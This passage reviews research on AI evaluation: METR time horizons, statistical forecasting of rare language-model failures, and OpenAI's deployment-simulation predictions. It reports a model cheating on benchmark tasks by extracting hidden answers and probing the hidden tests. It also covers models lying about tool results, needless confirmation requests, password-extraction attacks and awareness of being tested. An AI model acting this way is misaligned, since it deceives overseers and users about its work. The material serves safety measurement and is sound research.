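Estimates become less certain as models approach the limit of the suite's hardest tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 an estimated 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that the model solved some of the hardest tasks, which left too few failures to put a firm upper limit on its ability. METR has warned since May 2026 that values above 16 hours are unreliable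 with that suite.

In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) explains that results on short tasks can strongly affect estimates for long ones. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there make the fitted curve shallower, which lengthens the 50% horizon and shortens the 80% horizon. METR tested this by changing every result of Opus 4.6 on tasks under 15 minutes to a success. Although this only improved the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled.

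The note also compares other curves. For recent models, reasonable alternatives shortened the 50% horizon by up to 35% and lengthened the 80% horizon by up to 100%. METR tested each curve's predictions by repeatedly leaving out a family of similar tasks, fitting the curve to the rest and checking its predictions for the missing family. A logistic curve with the same slope for every model predicted best. The usual logistic curve, the Weibull curve and several others all did about equally well.

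One of these others was a logistic curve multiplied by 0.995, to allow for occasional failures on even trivial tasks. Under that curve, no task is short enough for 99.9% success. The data therefore cannot distinguish a model that reaches 99.9% on very short tasks from one that never reaches it. (Researchers who forecast a model's rarest outputs use a different family, extreme-value curves.)

Task lengths are uncertain too. METR calculates that 80% of individual human times are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. It considers the choice of tasks a larger source of error than the choice of curve. When it removed the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the suite, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes.

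In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) dropped the assumption that difficulty for an AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. In their more flexible fit, difficulty is almost flat for tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes. If an agent's success rate is near 80% in that range, a small change in its results could therefore move its 80% time horizon, the task length at which its fitted success rate is 80%, by many minutes. The slope measured on longer tasks is also a poor guide to how success rates change across shorter ones.

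Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's latest update in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that should take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The new tasks can narrow the interval around a 50% horizon of many hours, but they can't show whether an agent completes four-minute jobs 99% of the time.

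### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

The curve also depends on what counts as a failure. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and caught it cheating more often than any other public model METR had run with the same basic agent software. On one task the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer, and on another it used its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests.

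| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

All three estimates use the same model, tasks and type of curve. The scoring rule alone changes the result by a factor of more than 20. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement.

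The best rule depends on the question. The standard method may underestimate what the model can do, because a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly. But if the question is whether the model is safe to leave unsupervised, cheating is itself a failure, whether or not the model could have done the work.

### What a horizon would need to support a safety claim

METR presents time horizons as a measure of capability, not safety, and its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol focused on capability rather than alignment (whether a model pursues the goals its developers intend). In a January note published by METR (2026), one of the horizon paper's main authors warned that many people overstate the precision of the measurements and draw conclusions that the evidence doesn't fully support.

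Horizons can still help argue that a model is not yet capable enough to be dangerous. That argument requires an upper limit on the model's ability, which the suite cannot provide for the strongest models. METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, but based this on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend. A company that wants to rely on an agent needs a lower limit on how often it succeeds.

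For that purpose, failure would have to mean harm. METR's pass-or-fail scoring counts giving up and deleting a user's files as the same failure, and an agent can complete a task while doing damage along the way. The tasks would also have to resemble the agent's operational profile. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes METR's list of ways the tasks differ from real work: a program can score every task, no task involves other agents, and very few punish mistakes. The last difference matters most for safety, because an agent can often try again after an error in a test environment, whereas the same error in a company's live database may be permanent.

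Finally, the tests would have to demonstrate the claimed success rate without relying on the curve. Even for 99% success, the 299 failure-free trials required would have to use different tasks of the relevant kind and length, since repeated runs of one task are not independent. METR's entire suite has only 228 tasks.

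## Forecasting a language model's rarest failures

Running an agent on the same task again does not add an independent trial, but it can show how close the task comes to failing. Language models choose each token partly at random, so a model may refuse a request 9,999 times and answer it on the next try. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, turned such near misses into a forecast. They measure the risk of each query in a test of at most 1,000 and extrapolate to the worst query among tens of thousands. (OpenAI forecasts commoner misbehaviour from real conversations.)

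### Measuring near misses

The elicitation probability *p* of a query is the chance that a single response to it shows a given unwanted behaviour. If a model gives harmful instructions in three of 10,000 responses to the same query, *p* is about 0.0003. A test that samples only one response will almost certainly record a pass, as it would if *p* were zero.

Elicitation probabilities vary widely between queries, and much of the risk comes from the few with the highest values. Jones and colleagues therefore try to predict the level that only one query in *n* reaches, which is roughly the elicitation probability of the worst query among *n*. They also forecast the aggregate risk, the chance of at least one harmful output when each query gets one response:

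1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ).

Aggregate risk can be high even when each query is very unlikely to elicit a failure. If 100,000 queries each have an elicitation probability of 0.00005 (1 in 20,000), the aggregate risk is 99.3%.

### A line through the ten highest scores

To extrapolate, Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability to a score,

ψ = −log(−log *p*).

The score is −2.22 when *p* is 0.0001 and 0.37 when *p* is 0.5, and it rises without limit as *p* approaches 1. A straight line through the scores can therefore continue indefinitely without predicting a probability above 1.

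The reason to expect a straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, such as the worst flood in a century. Under fairly general conditions, the highest of many independent values follows one of three families of distributions. In one of them, the Gumbel distribution, the share of values above a high threshold shrinks by the same factor each time the threshold rises by a fixed amount. If *S*(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, then for high scores

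log *S*(ψ) ≈ *a*ψ + *b*,

where *a* is negative. The score that one query in *n* exceeds has *S* = 1/*n*, so it is

ψ(*n*) ≈ −(log *n* + *b*)/*a*.

Each tenfold increase in the number of queries therefore adds the same amount to the top score.

The theory does not determine which of the three families applies. Jones and colleagues expect the Gumbel by analogy with training, where a model's prediction error falls along a straight line on a logarithmic plot as computing power grows. They reason that searching more queries for the worst one is like adding steps of optimisation. This is a plausible reason to use the Gumbel in a reliability fit, but it does not explain why a particular query gets past a model's safety training.

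The method fits the line by least squares to the ten highest scores in the test. With 1,000 test queries, the highest score represents one query in 1,000 and the tenth highest represents one in 100. Suppose the highest score corresponds to an elicitation probability of 0.001 and the tenth highest to 0.0001. A line through only these two points gives the following forecast.

| Number of queries | Score of the worst | Elicitation probability of the worst | |
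|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.22 | 0.0001 | measured |
| 1,000 | −1.93 | 0.001 | measured |
| 10,000 | −1.65 | 0.006 | forecast |
| 100,000 | −1.36 | 0.02 | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | −1.07 | 0.05 | forecast |

Written as a power of ten, the probability has an exponent of −4 at 100 queries and −3 at 1,000, so the exponent shrinks by a quarter. It shrinks by another quarter with each further factor of ten, which gives −3 × 0.75² = −1.69 for 100,000 queries, or a probability of about 0.02. A straight line through the logarithms of the probabilities would predict 0.1 for 100,000 queries and 10 for ten million, which is impossible because a probability can't exceed 1.

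A conventional test that sampled one response to each of the same 1,000 queries would have at most an 11% chance of finding any failure. The forecast uses information that such a test discards, but it depends heavily on a few queries. If the top query's elicitation probability were 0.0005 instead of 0.001, the forecast for 100,000 queries would be 0.006; if it were 0.002, the forecast would be 0.06. Fitting the line to ten points makes it steadier than fitting it to two, but Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their forecasts are still sensitive to which queries happen to be in the test.

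### How accurate the forecasts were

To check the method, the researchers needed deployments in which they could find the worst query. A version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet that was trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 queries on each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. The researchers randomly split each topic's queries into test sets of 100 to 1,000 and larger sets of 10,000 to 90,000 to simulate deployments. They did this for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models of both, which had not yet been trained as assistants.

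The rival method fitted a bell curve to all the test scores and used it to calculate the highest score to expect. Jones and colleagues call this method log-normal because the logarithm of −log *p* follows a bell curve. Ordinary queries influence this curve much more than they do a line through the top ten scores.

| Result | Line through the top ten | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Average error for the worst query, in powers of ten | 1.7 | 2.4 |
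| Share of those forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |
| Average error for the share of queries above a danger threshold, in powers of ten | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Average error for aggregate risk, in powers of ten | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of about 50, and one of 2.4 is a factor of about 250. The line's forecasts for the worst query were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. Since the average error was still 1.7, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. Larger tests reduced the average error, which fell from 2.15 powers of ten with 100 test queries to 1.29 with 1,000 for deployments of 10,000 queries.

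These figures measure the probability that the model produces one exact sentence, which researchers can calculate from the model's token probabilities without sampling. A model can give the same dangerous information in many other words, so this probability may be far below the probability of harm. Most of the values were tiny, and the average error, measured as a plain difference in probability, was less than 0.02.

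A smaller experiment measured something closer to actual harm. Jones and colleagues drew 100 to 500 responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 queries on a topic and counted the responses that contained a key word. Their forecasts for the worst query in deployment were off by a factor of 1.5 on average, compared with a factor of 3 for assuming it would be only as bad as the worst query in the test. When a deployment query reached an elicitation probability of 0.5 but no test query had, the forecasts predicted this 75% of the time. However, a response can contain the key word without giving usable instructions, and these deployments had at most 10,000 queries.

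The two experiments have different implications for a safety margin. Suppose a developer considers an elicitation probability of 0.1 unacceptable and the forecast for the worst query is 0.02. With an error factor of 1.5, the true value would be at most 0.03 and the margin would hold. With an error factor of 50, the worst query might elicit the failure on almost every try. As with the shuttle's temperature record, a forecast like this can justify a delay with much less evidence behind it than a launch would require.

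Jones and colleagues argue that forecasting for billions of queries requires only slightly more extrapolation on their plot. But the ten highest scores span a factor of ten in the number of queries, and the simulated deployments were at most about 1,000 times as large as the tests. A billion queries would be a million times as many as in their largest test, and nobody has checked whether the line stays straight that far out. The forecast also assumes that the billion queries are of the same kind as those tested.

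### Kinds of query that the test lacks

The forecast assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. This was true in the experiments because both sets were drawn from one pool. In real use, queries can change as people rephrase refused requests and find new uses for the model. Jones and colleagues suggest drawing test queries from past conversations or a small trial release, but they did not study how such changes would affect the forecast.

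Even a test drawn from the right distribution may be too small to include every important kind of query. Suppose one query in 5,000 uses a trick that defeats the model's safeguards. A test of 1,000 queries has an 82% chance of containing none, while a deployment of 100,000 queries would contain about 20. If the test contains none, the line describes only ordinary queries, and the worst deployment query may lie far above it.

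Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the forecast on prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. They measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, which they chose because the error was large, a forecast based on 250 prompts underestimated the highest probability among another 2,050 prompts by a factor of about 60.

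The forecast's error can be divided into three parts. Chance variation in the top ten scores tends to make the forecast too high, which fits Jones and colleagues' finding that only 34% of their forecasts were too low. Curvature in the tail can push the forecast either way. If a kind of query is missing from the test, the forecast will be too low. For each topic, Jones and colleagues generated their queries by giving one model the same instructions 100,000 times, so those queries were probably more alike than real users' prompts.

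A close average match between the test and deployment distributions does little to make this forecast reliable. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions can be nearly the same by standard measures and still have very different worst cases in a large enough deployment. A developer who checks only that test queries resemble real ones overall has therefore not checked whether the worst cases match, which matters most for this forecast.

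### Training a model to fail predictably

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model so that the forecast is more accurate. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of tasks at random into a small test and a large simulated deployment. They forecast the highest deployment scores from the test and adjust the model to reduce the forecast's error.

In the main language-model experiment, a small model had instructions never to reveal a password, and the prompts tried to extract it. About 0.3% of the prompts were attacks optimised against that model. Most tests of 44 prompts contained none of these attacks, while most deployments of 891 prompts contained at least one. Training reduced the squared error of the forecast about 60-fold on passwords the model had not seen in training. Ordinary training to lower the risk reduced that error less than 6-fold. Both methods made the password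 far less likely to leak.

A more predictable model is not necessarily safer. Schwarzer and Niekum normally block adjustments that would raise a task's risk. In a version without this safeguard, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of a leak rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. The researchers' first attempts on the toxic prompts also ruined the models' replies, as did ordinary risk training, but a gentler version kept the replies normal and reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2.

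The training works only if the large task set already includes the rare kinds of query, so it cannot prepare a model for an attack that nobody has sampled. It may also lower a model's measured score without making the model safer, for example by teaching it to reveal the password later in the reply. Schwarzer and Niekum looked for this in 8,064 longer replies from a 4-billion-parameter model. The original model leaked the password in 388 of them and the trained model in none. They have not tried the method on models with more than 8 billion parameters.

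### Sampling from a model that fails more often

All of these forecasts need an elicitation probability for each test query, and measuring a small probability takes many responses. When *p* is 0.0001, a developer who draws 500 responses has a 95% chance of seeing no failure. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce the number of responses needed with importance sampling, a standard statistical method for rare events. They draw responses from an altered copy of the model that fails more often, then correct the estimate for the alteration.

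Let *f*(*x*) be the probability that the original model gives response *x*, and *g*(*x*) the probability that the altered copy gives it. Let *h*(*x*) be 1 if the response is harmful and 0 if it is not. After *k* responses *x*₁ to *x*ₖ from the altered copy, the estimate for the original is

*p* ≈ (1/*k*) Σ *h*(*x*ᵢ) *f*(*x*ᵢ)/*g*(*x*ᵢ).

Suppose the original model gives a harmful response 0.01% of the time and the altered copy does so 20% of the time. If the copy makes every harmful response more likely by the same factor, each harmful response has a weight of 0.0001/0.2 = 0.0005. About 100 of 500 responses from the copy will be harmful, so the estimate is 100 × 0.0005/500 = 0.0001, which matches the original model's rate of 0.01%.

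Real copies do not make every harmful response equally more likely, so they reduce the number of responses needed by less than this example implies. Angell and colleagues matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses, and could estimate probabilities of around 0.0001 from 500 responses. The method requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders cannot apply it to most commercial models.

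Before using the altered copies, the researchers sampled five ordinary models directly to show why repeated sampling matters. They gave each model 313 harmful requests, none worded to get around its safeguards. For each request, they first generated one response by always choosing the model's most likely next token, then drew 10,000 random responses.

| Model | Requests with a harmful output, single response | After 10,000 responses |
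|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

An automated judge decided which outputs were harmful, and a request counted as a failure if the judge flagged even one response, so the result is sensitive to the judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000, a perfectly safe model that gave 10,000 responses to each request would still appear to fail on 63% of requests. The real rate of false alarms was probably much lower, because for 82% of the requests given to Olmo-3-7B, the judge flagged none of the 10,000 responses. The judge could still err more often on another model's style of answer.

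Small changes in a request's wording greatly changed the estimated chance of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to defeat any safeguards. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B was about one in 8 million with the original wording and 28% with the most harmful rewrite. Ordinary sampling confirmed that the riskiest rewrites were dangerous, but its 10,000 responses were too few to check the one-in-8-million estimate. A developer who tests one wording of each request may therefore miss most of the risk, even if the requests cover every topic.

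Angell and colleagues also used their estimates to predict the worst risk among unseen queries, and the predictions were close. If a share *F* of test queries has an elicitation probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of *n* new queries exceeds τ is 1 − *F*^*n*. For example, if one query in 1,000 exceeds τ, the chance is 63% for 1,000 new queries. But their trial was easier than those of Jones and colleagues. Angell and colleagues put 30% of the rewrites in the test and the rest in the simulated deployment, so the deployment was little more than twice the size of the test. Almost every deployment query was also a rewording of a request in the test.

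### Failures that the altered copy misses

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, explain how importance sampling can go wrong. If μ is the true failure probability, *r* is the altered copy's failure rate and *N* is the number of responses, the variance of the estimate is

(μ²/*N*) × (1 − *r* + *D*)/*r*,

where *D* measures how unevenly the copy amplifies the different ways to fail. Raising *r* helps only if *D* stays small.

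Suppose a model can fail in two ways, each with a probability of 0.00005, for a total of 0.0001. The altered copy fails in the first way in 20% of responses and in the second in only one response per million. In 500 responses, a developer will probably see about 100 failures of the first kind and none of the second. The estimate will then be 0.00005, half the true value, and the developer won't be able to tell from the sample that it is too low. In about one in 2,000 such tests, a single failure of the second kind will appear, with a weight of 50, and raise the estimate to 10%. Almost every estimate is therefore too low, even though the estimates are correct on average.

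This is the same coverage problem, but among a model's possible answers instead of its inputs. Yang and colleagues adjust the copy in repeated rounds, penalise it for concentrating on a few ways to fail, and monitor how much the weights vary. They acknowledge that these checks cannot prove the copy covers failures that have not appeared.

Their method can start without any examples of the failure, whereas Angell and colleagues need examples to build and tune their copies. For this method, a developer instead supplies a related signal that the model can produce more easily. If the failure is an unauthorised deletion of data, for example, the signal might be whether the agent issues any delete command. The signal need not identify failures exactly, but it must cover the important ways they happen.

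Yang and colleagues tested more than 300 rare events whose probabilities they could estimate independently, some as low as one in a billion. They used two models, with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. For one group of simple events involving particular tokens, with probabilities below one in 10 million, their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even counting the work of adjusting the copy of the model. On the smaller model, 95% of estimates for these events were, on average, within a factor of about 16 of the independent estimates. The results show that the method can work for probabilities as low as one in a billion when the failure is easy to define, but harmful failures seldom are.

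### Reaching a rare failure in steps

Splitting divides one rare event into a series of more common ones. A one-in-a-million event might be split into six steps, each with a 10% chance given the step before. Researchers estimate each step's probability separately and multiply the probabilities.

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) use splitting on models they can access only by sending prompts and reading the replies. They study extremely long responses, which waste computing power, and repetitive ones. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at its high reasoning setting, they set out to estimate the probability of a response of at least 20,000 tokens.

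They began with 1,000 prompts and kept the 100 that led to the longest responses, all above 878 tokens. By making small random changes to these, they built a new set of 1,000 whose responses all passed that length. The longest tenth of the new set exceeded 1,719 tokens, and the longest tenth of the next exceeded 8,118. In the last set, about a third reached 20,000 tokens, so the estimate was

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 = 0.000335.

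This took 3,700 responses, among which ordinary sampling would find about one such failure. For GPT-5.4, the estimate was 1.3%.

Eshra and colleagues generated the prompts, which were strings of tokens, from random numbers with the help of a separate model, rather than using questions that people had asked. When they changed that separate model, some estimates moved by up to a factor of 100. For NVIDIA's Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2, the estimated chance of an extremely long response fell from 55% to 0.9%. They therefore describe their results as a way to compare models on the same prompts, not as failure rates in real use. The averages of their repeated estimates agreed with ordinary sampling in all four cases where they compared the two, but they don't claim that their estimates are accurate for much rarer events.

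Splitting also needs a measure that rises gradually as a failure approaches. Response length rises this way, but many serious failures have no such measure. An agent that deletes a company's database may behave normally until it issues the command. Yang and colleagues cite this difficulty as a reason to guide the search with a separate signal.

### What a model's internals add

Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can measure near misses that never appear in its output. Wu and Hilton studied a simple version of this problem in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), where they asked how often a random input makes a chosen token the model's most likely next token. The event involves a single token and no judgement of harm, so researchers can check an estimate against a direct count.

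Parulekar and Liu (2026) describe the original methods and add a new one in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. They use the same small models, with one to four layers, and tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Wu and Hilton had obtained the reference values by running each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs. A one-in-a-billion token would appear only about four times in that many inputs, so the rarest reference values are uncertain.

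Some of Wu and Hilton's methods search for inputs that produce the token and then apply importance sampling. For the rarest tokens, these methods often find no such inputs and return an estimate of zero, which a developer could mistake for proof of safety. Another method records the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, just before it chooses a token. It splits each record into a part that favours the target token and a remainder, then pairs each of these parts with every remainder. 10,000 recorded inputs yield 100 million combinations, some of which may produce the target token even if no recorded input did.

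The recombination treats the two parts as independent, which they may not be in real activations. Parulekar and Liu find that the method tends to overestimate probabilities, most of all for the rarest tokens. Their alternative applies splitting to the activations. It measures how far the target token trails the leading one, keeps the activations where the gap is smallest, varies them and repeats the process. Its estimates were closer to the true values on average, but their errors varied more from token to token.

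Which method is better depends on how harmful underestimates are compared with overestimates. When Parulekar and Liu penalised the two about equally, their own method did best on two of the three models and roughly tied on the third. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, the recombination method did better because it tends to overestimate. A developer who wants a safety margin might reasonably prefer the recombination method, provided it also overestimates on the developer's model.

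Access to activations makes it possible to estimate the probability of events that ordinary sampling would almost never produce, but it still requires fitting a distribution. The splitting method assumes that activations follow a particular distribution, chosen partly because it performed better than a bell curve in tuning. Parulekar and Liu trace some of their worst underestimates to mismatches between the assumed and real distributions. They know how each activation determines the next token, but not how often the model's inputs produce the dangerous activations.

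Estimating that frequency without samples would require calculating it from the model's weights and a description of its inputs. Parulekar and Liu report that Wu and colleagues (2026) have done this for wide neural networks by working out how the distribution of activations changes from layer to layer. Their calculation can be more accurate than sampling, including for rare events. But they used untrained networks with random weights, and the inputs followed a bell curve. A trained language model's weights are shaped by its data, and its inputs are written by people. Nobody can yet describe either with a comparable formula.

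## OpenAI's predictions of misbehaviour rates before release

OpenAI predicts how often a new model will misbehave by replaying past users' conversations with it, then measures the real rate after release. It uses these records because nobody has a formula for what people will write to a chatbot. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, call this method deployment simulation and report how well it predicted misbehaviour rates for three releases in the GPT-5 series. They work at OpenAI, so the company is judging its own method, on data that outsiders cannot see.

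### From old conversations to a forecast

The researchers start with conversations between users and the model already in service. They pick user messages at random and delete everything after each one. The new model then writes the next reply. For example, if a user asked GPT-5.2 when a museum opens, GPT-5.4 gets the same question and everything before it, but not GPT-5.2's answer.

An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet. The researchers set grading instructions for each kind they decide to track, and another model, GPT-5 Thinking, uses them to label every reply. The share of replies it flags is the forecast. After release, the same grader applies the same instructions to the new model's real replies, and the researchers compare the two rates.

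The method samples the operational profile directly, without using a curve. It assumes that next month's conversations will resemble last month's, and that the model behaves in the replay as it would in service.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, around 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. They used only conversations from people who let OpenAI train on their data, and removed identifying details. They left out business accounts, outside developers' applications and conversations with attached files, so the forecasts cover only some of the ways people use these models.

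OpenAI tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concern disallowed content, such as harassment, and most of the others concern deception, such as lying about what a tool returned. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 are retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered a first set of forecasts in early March 2026, before release. It then improved the simulation and registered a revised set on 20 April, after release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates. The main analysis uses the revised set.

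### How close the forecasts came

Across 60 forecasts, 20 for each of the three releases, predicted and real rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rate, and OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of a factor of 1.5. With that error, the forecast for a real rate of 10 per 100,000 would be either 15 or 6.7 per 100,000.

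The simulation's predictions correlate strongly with the actual rates, but so do simpler predictions, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for assuming that GPT-5.2's rates would persist.

| Flagged replies per 100,000 | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, predicted | GPT-5.4, real |
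|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The team had registered the hypothesis that the simulation would beat this naive forecast. They scored each forecast by how improbable it made the observed count. If *r* is the real rate, *p* the simulation's forecast and *b* the previous model's rate, the simulation's penalty minus the naive forecast's is close to

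*r* ln(*b*/*p*) + *p* − *b*

for rare behaviours, and a positive result means that the simulation did worse. For calculator hacking it is 35.2 × ln(11.0/1.7) + 1.7 − 11.0, or about 56. Lying about tools gives −97, because the simulation correctly predicted a threefold rise. Over all 20 categories the sum is +65, slightly in favour of the naive forecast, and the registered test (p = 0.66) gave no evidence that the simulation was better overall.

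A few categories dominate that sum. The fabricated facts category alone contributes about +100, and without it the simulation would have come out ahead. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report published with a later model, says the grader for this category is known to be less precise.

The simulation beat the naive forecast in eight of the 11 categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. The naive forecast assumes no change, so it does well when rates stay about the same, but a safety test is most useful when they change. Before release, however, a developer can't know which categories will change, only where the simulation's prediction differs from the old rate. In the published GPT-5.4 figures, the two differ by a factor of at least 1.5 in eight categories. The real rate moved in the predicted direction in five of them and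 in the opposite direction in three: harassment, fabricated facts and calculator hacking.

OpenAI predicts whether a misbehaviour rate will rise or fall by comparing a simulation of the new model with a simulation of the old one, so that a bias common to both cancels out. It compared these predictions with those from its usual test, Challenging Prompts, which consists of real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Among disallowed-content rates that changed by at least 1.5 times, the simulation got the direction right 92% of the time and Challenging Prompts 54%. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* lists the 92% among its key points.

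Those percentages come from 13 cases across three releases, of which the simulation got 12 right and Challenging Prompts seven. Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts were for extremism, where the test found no failures in either model and so could not predict a change. Without extremism, the simulation scores nine out of ten and Challenging Prompts seven. When smaller changes are counted too, the scores are 20 and 16 out of 27. The simulation is probably the better guide to direction, but the headline percentages overstate its advantage.

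To predict exact rates from Challenging Prompts scores, the researchers fitted a separate curve for each category, using data from only three earlier models. GPT-5.4 produced no failures on the prompts for non-violent wrongdoing, so the curve predicted a rate of 0.7 per 100,000. The simulation predicted 12.0, and the real rate was 11.4. The simulation's prediction was closer than the curve's in six of nine categories.

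The strength of this evidence depends on the version of the analysis. The forecasts registered before release gave a p-value of 0.13, and the April revision gave 0.006. After seeing the outcomes, the team corrected a mistake that had made Challenging Prompts look worse, which raised the p-value to 0.047. Williams and colleagues say the 0.047 result should not count as confirmatory. They also corrected a typing error that had favoured the simulation over the naive forecast.

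### Why the calculator forecast failed

In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser tool to do a calculation while behaving as though it had searched the web. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1. The simulation implied a rate of 17 cases per million GPT-5.4 replies, but the real rate was 352 per million, about 21 times as high. The simulation also wrongly implied a large drop from GPT-5.2's rate, when the real rate was well above it.

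Two things could have gone wrong. Users might have started different kinds of conversation with GPT-5.4, or the replay might not have reproduced the conditions of real use. To separate the two, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations after release. If *A* is the original forecast, *B* the rate in this second replay and *C* the real rate, then

*C*/*A* = (*B*/*A*) × (*C*/*B*).

*A* and *B* come from the same model in the same test environment, so *B*/*A* measures the effect of changed conversations. *B* and *C* come from the same model and the same kind of conversation, so *C*/*B* measures how unfaithful the environment is. Changed conversations produced an error of at most about 2.5 times in any category. For calculator hacking, the environment must therefore account for a factor of at least 21/2.5, or about eight.

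In some categories the two errors partly cancelled, so a forecast could be close to the real rate for the wrong reasons. The environment was the main cause of the largest errors. Williams and colleagues suspect this was because they generated the replies with different software from that used to serve ChatGPT, and say they have since addressed this. That is encouraging for the method, because a developer can repair its own test environment but can't control what users ask. It also means that the forecast failed to account for a condition in the test setup itself, and nothing in the forecast revealed this.

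A developer can look for such a fault before release by replaying the old model on its own conversations and comparing the result with its real record. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.5 before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour, and in several of the misaligned categories the error was too large to be chance. The check can't reveal a fault that affects only the new model, for instance one involving a tool that only the new model tends to misuse.

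Conversations also change while a single model is in service. For a typical category, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than between models, although changes to the system prompt (OpenAI's standing instructions to the model) may explain part of this. The team drew conversations from a long period and now thinks the most recent ones might give better forecasts.

### Whether the model can recognise the test

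A replay might also avoid evaluation awareness, because its prompts come from real people. Williams and colleagues compared GPT-5.2's behaviour in real conversations, replays of those conversations and traditional tests, including tests of scheming, programming and competition mathematics. Separate copies of GPT-5.2 read the transcripts and judged whether each came from a test. Other monitors searched the model's chain of thought, its written reasoning before a reply, for signs that it was thinking about being tested or supervised.

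| Share of transcripts | Real conversations | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|
| Detector labels it a test | 5.38% | 98.9% to 100% |
| Model reasons about how it will be graded or monitored | 0.12% | 0.84% to 76.0% |
| Model writes that someone is testing its alignment | 0.018% | 1.2% to 26.8% (alignment tests only) |

The detector labelled 5.1% of the replays as tests, almost the same share as of real conversations. The other two rates were within a factor of 2.6 of the real ones. Traditional tests seem to have been recognisable mainly by their format, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called "solution.py". Some real users also give ChatGPT school assignments or try out its abilities, which explains many of the false alarms.

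This is good evidence that replays look like real use to GPT-5.2, but the replays continued GPT-5.2's own conversations. In an actual forecast, an older model wrote the earlier replies, and a new model might notice that they are not its own. The comparison also left out Challenging Prompts, which come from real conversations too. OpenAI acknowledges that many of its existing tests draw on real traffic and don't have the problem of looking like tests, so the advantage of replays is over invented tests. A low rate of recognition also doesn't guarantee an accurate forecast, because a model can behave differently in a different environment without noticing the difference.

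### Replaying agents with simulated tools

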